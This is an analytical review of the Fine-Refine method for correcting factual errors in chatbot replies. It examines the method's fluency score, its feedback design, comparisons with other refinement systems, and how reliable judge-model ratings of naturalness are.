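Chen and colleagues designed the score to compare units within the same reply. That choice has some odd consequences, which are deductions from the formula and not findings from their experiments:

| Perplexities of the units | Fluency scores |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 |
| 40 and 42 | 1 and 0 |
| 40 and 400 | 1 and 0 |
| 40, 60, 80 and 120 | 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 |
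| 400, 600, 800 and 1,200 | 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 |
| 40, 60, 80 and 400 | 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0 |

If a reply has only one unit, that unit always scores 1, even if it is gibberish, because it has the lowest perplexity in the reply. If there are two units with different perplexities, the lower one scores 1 and the higher one about 0, however large or small the gap. Multiplying every unit's perplexity by ten doesn't change the scores. A single unit with extremely high perplexity pushes all the others close to 1, which hides the differences between them.

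The two units in the decan exchange had fluency scores of exactly 0 and 1, which the formula gives for any two units with unequal perplexities. GPT-2 assigned the unit that scored 0 a higher perplexity than the other, and the score means only that.

The scores can't show progress from one draft to the next either. Suppose the rewriting model removes Cuiabá and the second mention of Bahia. The units about the 16 teams and about Bahia keep their perplexities of 60 and 40, but the 16-teams unit now has the highest perplexity in the reply, so its fluency score falls from 0.75 to 0 even though its wording hasn't changed.

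There is a more basic problem with what GPT-2 reads. It scores the units, and the units are the splitting model's wording, not the chatbot's. In the published decan example both units begin with "Speaker B says", which the chatbot never wrote. (Taken literally, "Speaker B says there are 36 signs in the decan" is true as soon as Speaker B has said it. The verifier evidently judged the claim inside the sentence, but the wording invites a mistake.)

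A warm reply and a stiff one could therefore split into the same atomic units and get the same fluency scores. Splitting can also fix bad writing before GPT-2 scores it. The refined football reply contained the awkward sentence "Some of the notable teams included Bahia." As an atomic unit, this might become "Bahia was a notable team", which reads normally, so the next round's feedback would not show the problem.

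Chen and colleagues included the fluency score to stop factual edits from making replies harder to read, but its design is poorly suited to that purpose. A better measure would calculate the perplexity of the whole reply, exactly as written, given the conversation, and report whether perplexity had risen or fallen since the last draft. Rare names would still distort this measure, but it would at least respond to clumsy edits.

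### Feedback without weights

A numerical training reward needs a rule for how much fluency to give up for a correct fact, but Fine-Refine's feedback has none. If correcting a unit would make the reply sound stilted, whether the rewriting model corrects it anyway depends on the instruction's wording and the model's training, so two models could produce different rewrites from the same feedback. The only way to find out how a model balances accuracy and fluency is to change part of the feedback and compare the rewrites.

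Text feedback has an advantage over a single number because it can identify which part of a reply needs work. If the feedback identifies Cuiabá as wrong, the model can try to write a new sentence that is both true and natural. A total score of 0.7 for the whole reply would not show where the error is.

The labels benefit more from this advantage than the fluency scores do. A "Refutes" label next to a statement is almost an instruction, but a fluency score of 0.5 next to a statement that doesn't appear in the reply doesn't show which words are awkward or how to improve them. The labels therefore probably influence the rewrite more, even though both appear in the same format.

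According to the equations, the rewriting model receives the units, labels and scores, but not the four Wikipedia passages or the verifier's reasoning. The feedback therefore marks Cuiabá as wrong without showing which clubs took part. The model can either supply another club from memory, which risks a new error, or delete the name. Deleting is safer, which may be why the refined football reply named only one team.

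"Not Enough Information" is even harder to act on, because the feedback looks the same for an opinion, an invention and a true statement for which the search found the wrong passages. The best response would be to keep the opinion, delete the invention and perhaps hedge the true statement.

### Repetition and cost

One rewrite may miss some errors or introduce new ones, so Fine-Refine repeats the whole procedure:

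$$U^{(l+1)} = M\big(r,\; \mathcal{U},\; U^{(l)},\; S^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the language model, $r$ is the instruction to rewrite, $\mathcal{U}$ is the conversation, $U^{(l)}$ is the reply after $l$ rounds, and $S^{(l)}$ is the feedback on that reply. Each round splits the latest reply again and computes new labels and fluency scores. Chen and colleagues stop after three rounds in their main experiments.

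The equations contain no rule for stopping early. A reply whose units all have the label "Supports" still goes through the remaining rounds, and unless its perplexities are all equal, one of its units will have a fluency score of about 0. That low score can prompt the model to change a reply that may need no change. The third round's feedback describes the second round's reply, so nothing checks the final version, and any error introduced in the last rewrite reaches the user.

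The replies split into 8.22 units on average, so one round takes about ten calls to the main model: one to split the reply, 8.22 to verify the units and one to rewrite. It also takes about eight searches, which return about 33 passages in total, and eight perplexity calculations, which need little compute because GPT-2 is small. Three rounds take about 31 calls if the number of units stays the same. The process raises the dialogue fact score by up to 7.63 points but slightly reduces naturalness.

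The delay need not grow as fast as the number of calls, because the verifier checks each unit independently and a computer could run all the checks at once. Each round must still split, check and rewrite in order, so three rounds take nine sequential steps before the user sees anything.

### Feedback on the whole reply

Self-Refine, an earlier method, takes about two model calls per round instead of ten. A model writes a reply, then comments on it and rewrites it using the comments, for as many rounds as the developer wants. The comments address the reply as a whole and cover several qualities, such as coherence and fluency. Chen and colleagues credit Self-Refine with impressive gains on tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematical reasoning, but object that comments on a whole reply are too vague to correct individual facts efficiently.

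The original feedback doesn't explicitly cover factual accuracy either. For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues had to add a factual judgement to it, using the same verifier and Wikipedia passages as in their own method.

Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*, tested a version in which the model comments on ten qualities, including relevance, informativeness and engagement. They used 100 conversations from each of three collections. PersonaChat consists of small talk between people with invented personal profiles, INSCIT of questions that Wikipedia can answer, and FoCus of questions that call for both facts and attention to the user's interests. GPT-4o mini rated each reply for coherence, naturalness, engagingness and groundedness, which is whether the reply correctly uses a fact supplied to the judge. The overall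 score is the average of the four on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Collection | Overall, no refinement | Overall, Self-Refine | Groundedness (0–1), no refinement | Groundedness (0–1), Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 35.0 | 58.4 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| INSCIT | 65.1 | 57.8 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| FoCus | 56.7 | 47.1 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The same procedure improved small talk but harmed replies that depended on facts. Those replies also became less natural, with scores falling from 2.36 to 2.19 on INSCIT and from 2.02 to 1.87 on FoCus. A model's general comments on its own work are apparently a poor substitute for evidence, and they don't reliably preserve naturalness either.

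### Explaining the error

In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested feedback that is more detailed than a label. Their "Detect, Critique, Refine" method corrects document summaries, so its results may not carry over to conversation.

A small fact-checking model called MiniCheck checks each sentence of the summary. For each sentence it flags, a critic model quotes the faulty phrase, explains the error and suggests a correction. A third model then receives the document, the summary and all the comments together, and edits the summary as little as possible. If MiniCheck flags nothing, the summary stays as it is.

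Wadhwa and colleagues trained Llama 3 to act as critic and editor by having it imitate GPT-4. On one of their two test sets, GPT-4 as judge gave the edited summary a higher rating than the original in 17% of cases, a lower one in 1% and the same rating in the rest. With only a general instruction to improve factual consistency, the trained editor achieved 11%. (More than half of the original summaries were correct to begin with, so neither figure could have been very high.)

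The critic's explanations improved the edits. When the critic only pointed out the faulty phrase and an ordinary Llama 3 did the editing, GPT-4's rating for factual consistency rose by an average of 0.19 on a five-point scale. When the critic also gave a reason and a suggested correction, the rating rose by 0.39. On the other test set, this fuller feedback raised the share of summaries that improved from 8% to 18%.

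If the same is true of conversation, Fine-Refine loses useful information when it discards the verifier's reasoning. A one-sentence explanation for each refuted unit would add little length and could include the right answer. For the football reply, it might name a club that did play.

A separate detector also helped the smaller models. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the critics' comments with errors that human annotators had described. Without a detector, the trained Llama 3 critic reported no error in 99% of these cases. When MiniCheck flagged the suspect sentences, the critic correctly identified 58% of the errors. GPT-4 did better without MiniCheck, identifying 76% of the errors compared with 61% with it. The models in the Fine-Refine experiments are about the size of that Llama 3 and do the verification themselves, though with a separate prompt and passages retrieved for each unit.

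Feedback in words also depends on the editing model to act on it. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 50 edited summaries per model and found that GPT-4 had acted on 92% of the feedback points, the trained Llama 3 on 96%, and a trained Llama 2 on 69%. When a model skips about three in ten points, the omissions in effect give the feedback a weighting that nobody chose.

Detect, Critique, Refine has no fluency score. Instead, it instructs the editor to make minimal edits, on the theory that a well-written text will stay well written if little of it changes. This is simpler than measuring fluency and avoids the problems of rescaling. However, minimal edits can also leave awkward text, such as a list of notable teams that contains only one team. For this reason, Wadhwa and colleagues give the editor all the comments at once, so that it can fit the changes into their context and keep the text coherent.

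### Separate agents for separate qualities

Jeong and colleagues propose MARA, a system that assigns each quality of a reply to a separate "agent", a language model with a prompt that gives it one role. One agent corrects facts, another adapts the reply to the user's profile (the "persona"), and another makes it coherent with the conversation. A planner reads the user's question and the first reply, then selects which agents to use and in what order. Each agent receives the latest reply and the planner's reasons, checks and rewrites the reply, and passes the new version on.

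MARA raised the overall score on all three collections, from 35.0 to 62.0 on PersonaChat, from 65.1 to 72.6 on INSCIT and from 56.7 to 74.5 on FoCus. Naturalness rose on PersonaChat and FoCus but fell on INSCIT, from 2.36 to 2.26. Eight human raters also preferred MARA's replies to 288 FoCus questions. In their ratings, naturalness rose from 2.47 to 2.61 and groundedness from 0.57 to 0.79. Factual accuracy and naturalness can improve together, at least when the first replies leave plenty of room for improvement in both.

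Dividing the work among agents may not be why naturalness improved. On FoCus, a single agent handling all three qualities scored 2.15 for naturalness, the same as MARA. MARA scored higher on groundedness (0.65 against 0.58) and engagingness (2.83 against 2.55).

The quality of the rewriting model seems to matter more. Most of MARA's agents were Claude Sonnet 3, but the one for facts was the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.5. With Sonnet 3 in every role, naturalness on FoCus was 1.98, slightly below the 2.02 of the unrefined replies. With Sonnet 3.5 in every role, it rose from 2.10 to 2.55. This supports the idea that a good enough writer can correct a reply without making it stilted. (There were smaller gains with GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, so the pattern isn't perfectly regular.)

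MARA has no explicit weights either, but the order of the agents has a similar effect. Jeong and colleagues compared three fixed orders on FoCus with the planner's choices, and with a version in which the agents worked independently before another model merged their rewrites:

| Arrangement | Coherence (1–3) | Groundedness (0–1) | Naturalness (1–3) | Engagingness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 2.39 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 2.15 |
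| Facts, coherence, persona | 2.54 | 0.56 | 1.99 | 2.85 |
| Coherence, persona, facts | 2.65 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 2.66 |
| Persona, facts, coherence | 2.56 | 0.59 | 1.96 | 2.68 |
| Independent rewrites, then merged | 2.57 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 2.75 |
| Planner chooses | 2.67 | 0.65 | 2.15 | 2.83 |

Among the fixed orders, groundedness was highest when the fact agent came last, and engagingness was highest when the persona agent came last. The last agent can overwrite what the others wrote, so its changes tend to have the most influence on the reply. Coherence doesn't follow this pattern, and some of the differences are small. Merging independent rewrites produced the least natural replies, perhaps because the final model had to combine three versions of the same text.

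The planner's version used an average of 4.4 agents per reply, including the one that wrote the first draft, so it needs far less computation than three rounds of Fine-Refine. Part of the saving comes from not retrieving evidence. The fact agent's prompt contains the topic and the conversation, and the agent corrects facts using what its model learned in training. Jeong and colleagues suggest adding retrieval in future work.

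Skipping agents also carries a risk, as one of their examples shows. A user looking at a historic building in Vermont asks what it is, and the first reply asks for more details. The planner selects the coherence and persona agents but skips the fact agent because the reply contains no facts to verify. The coherence agent then identifies the building as the Galusha House. The persona agent, writing for someone who likes historic houses, adds that it has ties to the Underground Railroad, the network that helped enslaved people escape. No agent checks these new claims. Fine-Refine would have split and checked them in its next round, unless they were added in the final round.

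## What happens to accuracy and naturalness when replies are refined?

Three rounds of Fine-Refine raised the fact score and lowered naturalness in all six of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. But the models that gained the most accuracy weren't the ones that lost the most naturalness, so the gain in accuracy can't fully explain the loss.

Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each replied to the 1,111 turns from HybriDialogue and the 1,973 from OpenDialKG, then refined their own replies. Gemma3-27B, a larger model from Google, rated the replies for context maintenance and naturalness on the usual scales from 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues chose it from three open models because its ratings agreed best overall with human ones. The table gives each model's fact score before refinement, then the changes after three rounds:

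| Model and test set | Fact score before | Change in fact score | Change in NEIP | Change in Maintains Context | Change in Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HybriDialogue | 77.41 | +3.21 | −4.31 | −0.056 | −0.173 |
| Llama, HybriDialogue | 79.74 | +6.15 | −8.94 | −0.073 | −0.172 |
| Qwen, HybriDialogue | 73.22 | +7.63 | −5.89 | −0.068 | −0.098 |
| Mistral, OpenDialKG | 86.79 | +0.02 | −3.08 | −0.043 | −0.287 |
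| Llama, OpenDialKG | 85.00 | +3.84 | −9.76 | −0.060 | −0.178 |
| Qwen, OpenDialKG | 84.16 | +3.75 | −2.37 | −0.011 | −0.016 |

In the largest gain, 7.63 points for Qwen on HybriDialogue, the share of checkable statements that were wrong fell by more than a quarter, from 26.8% to 19.2%. NEIP fell in all six pairs, so the models didn't raise their fact scores by shifting to statements that nobody can check.

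Chen and colleagues consider the loss of quality small and acceptable, citing Mistral's 5.87% drop in naturalness rating on HybriDialogue. But its rating on OpenDialKG fell by 9.8%. Percentages also make the losses look slightly smaller, because the scale starts at 1, not 0. A loss of 0.287 points would result if about 29 in every 100 replies dropped from "natural" to "strange".

The experiments also included two systems that retrieve evidence before they reply, G-Retriever and Self-RAG. Self-RAG learns when to retrieve text and whether the text supports its reply. Fine-Refine had a higher fact score than either system with every model on both test sets. Much of that lead comes from the newer models, since both retrieval systems run on the older Llama-2-7B. On OpenDialKG, Mistral scored 86.79 before refinement, already above G-Retriever (84.79) and Self-RAG (84.06).

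### The largest loss came with the smallest gain

Mistral gained only 0.02 points of accuracy on OpenDialKG but lost the most naturalness of the six model-dataset pairs. Qwen gained 3.75 points on the same conversations and lost almost no naturalness. We would expect the opposite if corrections made replies sound worse. Across the six pairs, larger accuracy gains went with smaller losses of naturalness, if anything, but six pairs are too few to conclude much.

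Mistral had the highest initial fact score and so the least to correct, but Fine-Refine makes a model rewrite every reply three times. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in professional Chinese writing, found that language models asked to correct a text tended to change it whether or not it needed correcting. They made more stylistic changes to cleaner text, often giving vague reasons such as "more formal". Something similar may have happened to Mistral's replies, and a more formal reply about a film would probably be less natural.

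Mistral's fact score didn't change, but the model could have corrected some errors and introduced as many new ones. Its NEIP fell by about three points, perhaps because the rewrites dropped opinions that had made the replies sound human.

### Does rewriting itself make replies less natural?

Self-Refine, which comments on the reply as a whole, gives some indication. These are its changes after three rounds, measured from the same starting replies:

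| Model and test set | Change in fact score | Change in NEIP | Change in Maintains Context | Change in Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HybriDialogue | +2.24 | +12.82 | −0.041 | −0.193 |
| Llama, HybriDialogue | +1.99 | +10.62 | +0.076 | −0.126 |
| Qwen, HybriDialogue | +2.44 | +7.73 | −0.003 | −0.065 |
| Mistral, OpenDialKG | −9.67 | +9.60 | −0.095 | −0.262 |
| Llama, OpenDialKG | +3.83 | +2.64 | −0.004 | −0.145 |
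| Qwen, OpenDialKG | +0.98 | +1.29 | −0.021 | −0.063 |

Self-Refine also reduced naturalness in all six pairs, by an average of 0.142, compared with 0.154 for Fine-Refine. But it improved accuracy far less, and on OpenDialKG it made Mistral's replies both less accurate and less natural.

The fact scores alone overstate Self-Refine's accuracy because they exclude unverifiable statements. For Llama on OpenDialKG, the two methods had nearly the same fact score (88.83 and 88.84), but 48.91% of statements were unverifiable after Self-Refine, compared with 36.51% after Fine-Refine. The supported share of all statements, which is roughly the fact score times (1 − NEIP), where NEIP is the unverifiable share, was about 46% before refinement, 45% after Self-Refine and 56% after Fine-Refine. By this calculation, Self-Refine lowered the supported share and Fine-Refine raised it in all six pairs.

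So a method can make replies less natural without making them better supported. Still, Self-Refine isn't a pure test of rewriting, because Chen and colleagues had added a factual judgement to its feedback. A closer test is available in their ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of the feedback to see what each part does. In the version called "Only Response", the feedback isn't divided into atomic units. Here are the naturalness ratings with that version and with the full feedback:

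| Model and test set | Unrefined | Only Response, one round | Full feedback, one round | Full feedback, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HybriDialogue | 2.948 | 2.919 | 2.876 | 2.775 |
| Llama, HybriDialogue | 2.724 | 2.687 | 2.605 | 2.552 |
| Qwen, HybriDialogue | 2.933 | 2.946 | 2.881 | 2.835 |
| Mistral, OpenDialKG | 2.914 | 2.804 | 2.735 | 2.627 |
| Llama, OpenDialKG | 2.690 | 2.694 | 2.614 | 2.512 |
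| Qwen, OpenDialKG | 2.965 | 2.970 | 2.961 | 2.949 |

On OpenDialKG, one "Only Response" rewrite lowered Mistral's naturalness score by 0.110, more than a third of the final loss. The rewrite also lowered the fact score by about a point, so better facts can't explain this part of the loss. On HybriDialogue, the same kind of rewrite lowered naturalness by 0.029 for Mistral and 0.037 for Llama. Naturalness rose very slightly in the other three model-dataset pairs.

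Rewriting itself therefore seems to carry part of the cost for Mistral, perhaps a little for Llama, and none for Qwen. The unit-by-unit feedback then lowered naturalness further in every pair, though only by 0.009 for Qwen on OpenDialKG. (The comparison would be firmer if Chen and colleagues specified what the "Only Response" feedback contained.)

With other models, rewriting has improved replies. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, tested it with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a blind comparison of dialogue replies, the researchers themselves preferred the refined version in 47.58% of cases and the original in 19.66%. They chose the reply that better fitted the task, which included being engaging and informative, so a reply could win without sounding more natural. In their example, a vague answer to someone interested in table tennis becomes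 a livelier one that describes the sport and asks whether the user has played before.

Repeated rewriting doesn't have to make a text worse either. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. With random word choice switched off, the changes shrank quickly, from about 6% of the text on average in the first revision to 0.03% in the tenth. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged ten of the abstracts and picked the final version as best every time. Its average ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5 for clarity and from 3.5 to 5.0 for scientific style, and stayed at 5.0 for technical fidelity.

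This shows that a rewrite doesn't have to do damage. It is weaker evidence about chat, because GPT-5.5 had no factual errors to remove and the aim was polish. Polish suits an abstract, but a model that moves every text towards the style it favours could easily make a casual reply sound less human.

### How many rounds are worth running?

Chen and colleagues report each round only for Qwen:

| Replies | Fact score, HybriDialogue | Natural, HybriDialogue | Fact score, OpenDialKG | Natural, OpenDialKG |
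|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 73.22 | 2.933 | 84.16 | 2.965 |
| Fine-Refine, round 1 | 79.39 | 2.881 | 87.36 | 2.961 |
| Fine-Refine, round 2 | 80.74 | 2.844 | 87.55 | 2.953 |
| Fine-Refine, round 3 | 80.85 | 2.835 | 87.91 | 2.949 |
| Self-Refine, round 1 | 61.31 | 1.038 | 74.47 | 1.331 |
| Self-Refine, round 2 | 74.70 | 2.871 | 84.68 | 2.902 |
| Self-Refine, round 3 | 75.66 | 2.868 | 85.14 | 2.902 |

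On HybriDialogue, the first round of Fine-Refine produced 6.17 of the 7.63 points gained in accuracy but only about half of the loss in naturalness. The third round added 0.11 points of accuracy. For Qwen, stopping after one round seems to be the better trade-off, and it takes a third as much computation as running all three.

The later rounds mattered more for the other two models. On HybriDialogue, Mistral made only about half of its gain in the first round, and Llama a little over half. On OpenDialKG, Mistral's accuracy fell by 0.48 points in the first round. The next two rounds brought it back to its starting level but lowered naturalness by a further 0.108.

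The best number of rounds may therefore differ from reply to reply, but Fine-Refine always keeps the last version. Madaan and colleagues ran into this problem when they had models invent acronyms, because a new version might be easier to pronounce but less closely related to the full name. They had the model score each quality in every round and kept the version with the highest total. A similar rule for chat could keep the original reply when refinement doesn't make it more accurate, though someone would have to decide how much each quality counts.

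Self-Refine's naturalness ratings are strangely low after the first round, at 1.038 and 1.331 on a scale that starts at 1. The judge must have given nearly every HybriDialogue reply about the lowest possible rating. Context maintenance was just as low, at 1.036 and 1.252. One round later, both ratings were above 2.85 on both test sets. The first output probably wasn't a usable reply, since ordinary awkwardness wouldn't cause such a sharp drop and recovery. Qwen may have written comments on the reply instead of a new version, and the second round may have turned that output back into a reply.

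Chen and colleagues don't explain these scores. A possible parallel comes from the original Self-Refine experiments, where Vicuna-13B, a smaller model, struggled to follow the instructions. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the right feedback, the model often repeated its first output or made up further conversation instead of refining its answer.

Whatever its cause, the first-round failure makes the comparison between the methods less fair. Self-Refine used at least one of its three rounds to recover from a failure that may have come from the prompt rather than the method. Its rise of 13.39 points between the first and second rounds on HybriDialogue is almost all recovery, because the second-round score is only 1.48 points above that of the unrefined replies. Without round-by-round results for Mistral and Llama, we can't tell whether they failed in the same way. If some of Mistral's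 replies were still broken after three rounds, that could help explain its drop of 9.67 points on OpenDialKG.

### Do the fluency scores help?

The ablation also tests whether the fluency scores protect naturalness, again after one round. "Only Fact" gives the model the atomic units with their factual labels, "Only Fluency" gives it the units with their fluency scores, and the full feedback gives it both. The first two columns of figures below show what happens when fluency scores join the labels. The last compares "Only Fluency" with "Only Response":

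| Model and test set | Fact score, full feedback minus Only Fact | Natural, full feedback minus Only Fact | Natural, Only Fluency minus Only Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HybriDialogue | −0.09 | +0.032 | −0.029 |
| Llama, HybriDialogue | −0.19 | +0.004 | −0.060 |
| Qwen, HybriDialogue | −0.03 | −0.011 | −0.031 |
| Mistral, OpenDialKG | −0.59 | +0.058 | −0.007 |
| Llama, OpenDialKG | −0.23 | +0.012 | −0.058 |
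| Qwen, OpenDialKG | +0.52 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Fine-Refine balances factuality and dialogue quality by combining the two signals. The results for Mistral partly support this. With labels alone, its naturalness on OpenDialKG fell by 0.237 in one round, and adding the fluency scores recovered about a quarter of that loss. The improvement was tiny for Llama, and Qwen showed none. Context maintenance improved only for Llama, by 0.019 and 0.008, and fell slightly for the other two models.

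Some of these differences are probably noise. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests, error bars or repeated runs for Fine-Refine, and they state in their 2025 paper that they ran every experiment once. If individual naturalness ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess because only the averages are public, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.02 on HybriDialogue and 0.016 on OpenDialKG. Mistral's improvement of 0.058 would then be well beyond chance, its improvement of 0.032 would be doubtful, and the other four differences would be indistinguishable from zero.

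The same kind of estimate for the fact scores, treating every unit as independent, gives a standard error of more than half a point, so none of the differences in the first column is convincing. In the main results, the gain of 7.63 points and most of the losses of naturalness are far too large to be due to chance. Qwen's loss of 0.016 on OpenDialKG could be due to chance.

In the last column, feedback that contained only units and fluency scores produced less natural replies than "Only Response" did in all six pairs, although some of the gaps are very small. The scores were meant to help a model write naturally, and any benefit should have been easiest to see here, because there were no factual labels to compete with them.

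Those versions differ in two ways, so the scores may not be why the reply sounds worse. The cause might be splitting the reply into units, or it might be the rescaling, which marks one unit as bad even when every unit reads well. Feedback containing only the units, without labels or scores, would separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include it.

Small models may also be poor at using feedback of any kind. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in mathematics, law, the humanities and other fields. After each attempt, they told the model which items on a checklist its answer had failed to satisfy. Llama-3.1-8B, which Fine-Refine uses, met the whole checklist for 1.4% of problems at the first attempt and 30.1% at the fifth. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 4.7% to 69.7%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 98.4%.

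These were exam questions, not conversations, but the feedback described what was missing, which a fluency score doesn't do. In another *RefineBench* test, models that received only half of the checklist as feedback handled those items well but had trouble with the rest. A model that behaves the same way with Fine-Refine's feedback will correct the false statements and leave any stiff wording in place.

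## How far can the scores be trusted?

Chen and colleagues report no human ratings of the refined replies. Language models rated the replies' naturalness and labelled their facts, so the gain in accuracy and the loss of naturalness are both differences between automatic scores. Some of these differences are large, but others are only a few hundredths of a point.

### Naturalness ratings from a judge model

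The rating procedure comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*. The judge model receives a description of the task and the criteria for one quality, writes its own list of evaluation steps, then reads a reply and fills in a score. Judge models nearly always choose whole numbers, and often the same number, so many replies tie. To separate them, G-Eval uses the probability $p(s)$ that the judge assigns to each possible score $s$:

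$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p(s) \times s$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a score of 3 and 0.1 to a score of 2, the reply gets 2.9. A weighting like this would explain how a single reply in the decan exchange could score 2.56.

It also makes small differences harder to interpret. A drop of 0.05 in the average could mean that 5 in 100 replies fell from a clear 3 to a clear 2, or that the judge gave a 3 a slightly lower probability for every reply, which a reader might never notice.

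Chen and colleagues tested three candidate judges on the replies that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected, 300 from PersonaChat and 360 from Topical-Chat, where people chat about facts supplied to them. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and one person's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

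| Rater | Context, PersonaChat | Natural, PersonaChat | Context, Topical-Chat | Natural, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.613 | 0.472 | 0.557 | 0.486 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.552 | 0.333 | 0.481 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.529 | 0.325 | 0.486 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.521 | 0.297 | 0.457 | 0.447 |

People don't agree very well about naturalness themselves. If their disagreements are random, even a judge that knew the consensus of a large group would correlate at only about 0.69 with any one person. By that standard Gemma is nearly as good as a human rater on Topical-Chat and clearly worse on PersonaChat. Topical-Chat is probably the better guide, since the *Fine-Refine* conversations also revolve around facts. (Gemma's lead over Qwen is within the margin of error, so the choice between them hardly matters.)

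These correlations describe single replies and are a reason not to read much into any one score. If Gemma's ratings and people's ratings had the same spread, then when Gemma rated one reply 0.1 higher than another, people would on average rate it only 0.03 higher on PersonaChat and 0.05 higher on Topical-Chat.

Average scores are more reliable than scores for single replies because random errors largely cancel out over 1,111 or 1,973 replies. Mehri and Eskenazi's automatic measure correlated with human ratings at only 0.42 and 0.48 for single replies, yet it ranked whole systems in the same order as people did. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants that talk with simulated users, had a similar result. Its judge agreed only moderately with people about the coherence of individual dialogues. But when people rated two systems significantly differently, it picked the one they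 rated higher 84.3% of the time for coherence and every time for naturalness.

Systematic errors don't cancel out in an average. If Gemma tends to mark down short replies and refinement shortens replies, the average score falls whether or not people find the new replies less natural. Repeating the ratings wouldn't expose such an error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models rated 300 GPT-2 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed almost perfectly, so the low correlations were due to the models' scoring.

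Mistral's loss of 0.287 points on OpenDialKG is therefore a real drop in Gemma's ratings, and people would probably notice it too, though perhaps not to the same degree. Qwen's loss of 0.016 on the same conversations could be chance, and so could most of the changes from adding fluency scores. Even if these changes are real, people might not notice them.

### Old replies and known biases

The replies used to choose the judge came from people and from small models of 2020 or earlier. On Topical-Chat, the human replies scored far higher for naturalness than the machine replies. Telling these groups apart is easier than comparing two versions of a modern reply that both score near 2.9.

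Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argue in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that such collections are out of date for testing judges. They had three annotators examine 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and none found a fluency problem. The annotators found some incoherent dialogues, but the judge models were poor at detecting them. None of the eight combinations of model and prompt correlated above 0.28 with the human coherence labels, and one of them, G-Eval with GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.17.

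Newer judge models still detect some kinds of fault poorly. In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), ten annotators looked for faults in 600 chatbot dialogues in six languages. Judge models, including GPT-5 and o3, came close to human performance at detecting factual errors and repetition. For lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the best had an F1 below 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that the judge reports). Naturalness wasn't one of the categories, but a reply that doesn't fit the mood of a conversation would surely sound unnatural.

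Zhang and Traum's *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Human and model judgements aligned closely, while both diverged from measures that count shared words. A judge's reliability apparently depends a good deal on the kind of dialogue and on which quality is being rated.

Judge models are best known for favoring longer answers, the first or last answer in a comparison, and their own output (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Order doesn't matter when the judge rates one reply at a time, and Gemma wasn't rating its own writing. Length might matter, since the refined football reply, for instance, dropped two of its three club names.

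A judge may also favour machine-written text in general. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written summaries. Those human judges barely agreed with each other, however. In *Fine-Refine*, the same model wrote both versions of each reply, so this bias should mostly cancel out. The bias isn't universal either. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o as judge didn't overrate GPT-4o's dialogues any more than those of other models.

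### Perplexity penalises unusual facts

*Fine-Refine* uses perplexity only in its feedback, so faults in that measure can distort the rewrites but not Gemma's ratings of them. Perplexity rises for a rare surname as well as for bad grammar, so it can also penalise a factual correction.

Suppose a reply says the Stade de France holds 80,000 people, and a correction changes this to the exact figure, 80,698. If GPT-2 gives the fragment "000" a probability of 1/2 after "80," and gives "698" a probability of 1/1,000, with everything else unchanged, the correction makes the whole sentence 500 times less probable. If the sentence has ten fragments, its perplexity rises by a factor of the tenth root of 500, or about 1.86, for example from 40 to 74, even though both versions are equally grammatical.

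The effect is stronger in short texts. The same change would multiply the perplexity of a five-fragment statement by about 3.5, but the perplexity of a forty-fragment reply by only 1.17. This matters for *Fine-Refine* because it scores short atomic units.

Mehri and Eskenazi include perplexity among the automatic measures that correlate poorly with human judgements of dialogue. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper allows a rough check of this, since it gives both GPT-2 perplexities and human fluency ratings (from 0 to 2) for twelve systems. On HybriDialogue, the correlation between the two works out at −0.82, so people tended to rate systems with lower perplexity as more fluent, as expected. On OpenDialKG it is +0.53, so systems with lower perplexity tended to get lower fluency ratings. For example, Flan-T5-XXL had a perplexity of 23.37 there and a fluency rating of 2.00, while ChatGLM-6B had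 a perplexity of 12.98 and a rating of 1.91.

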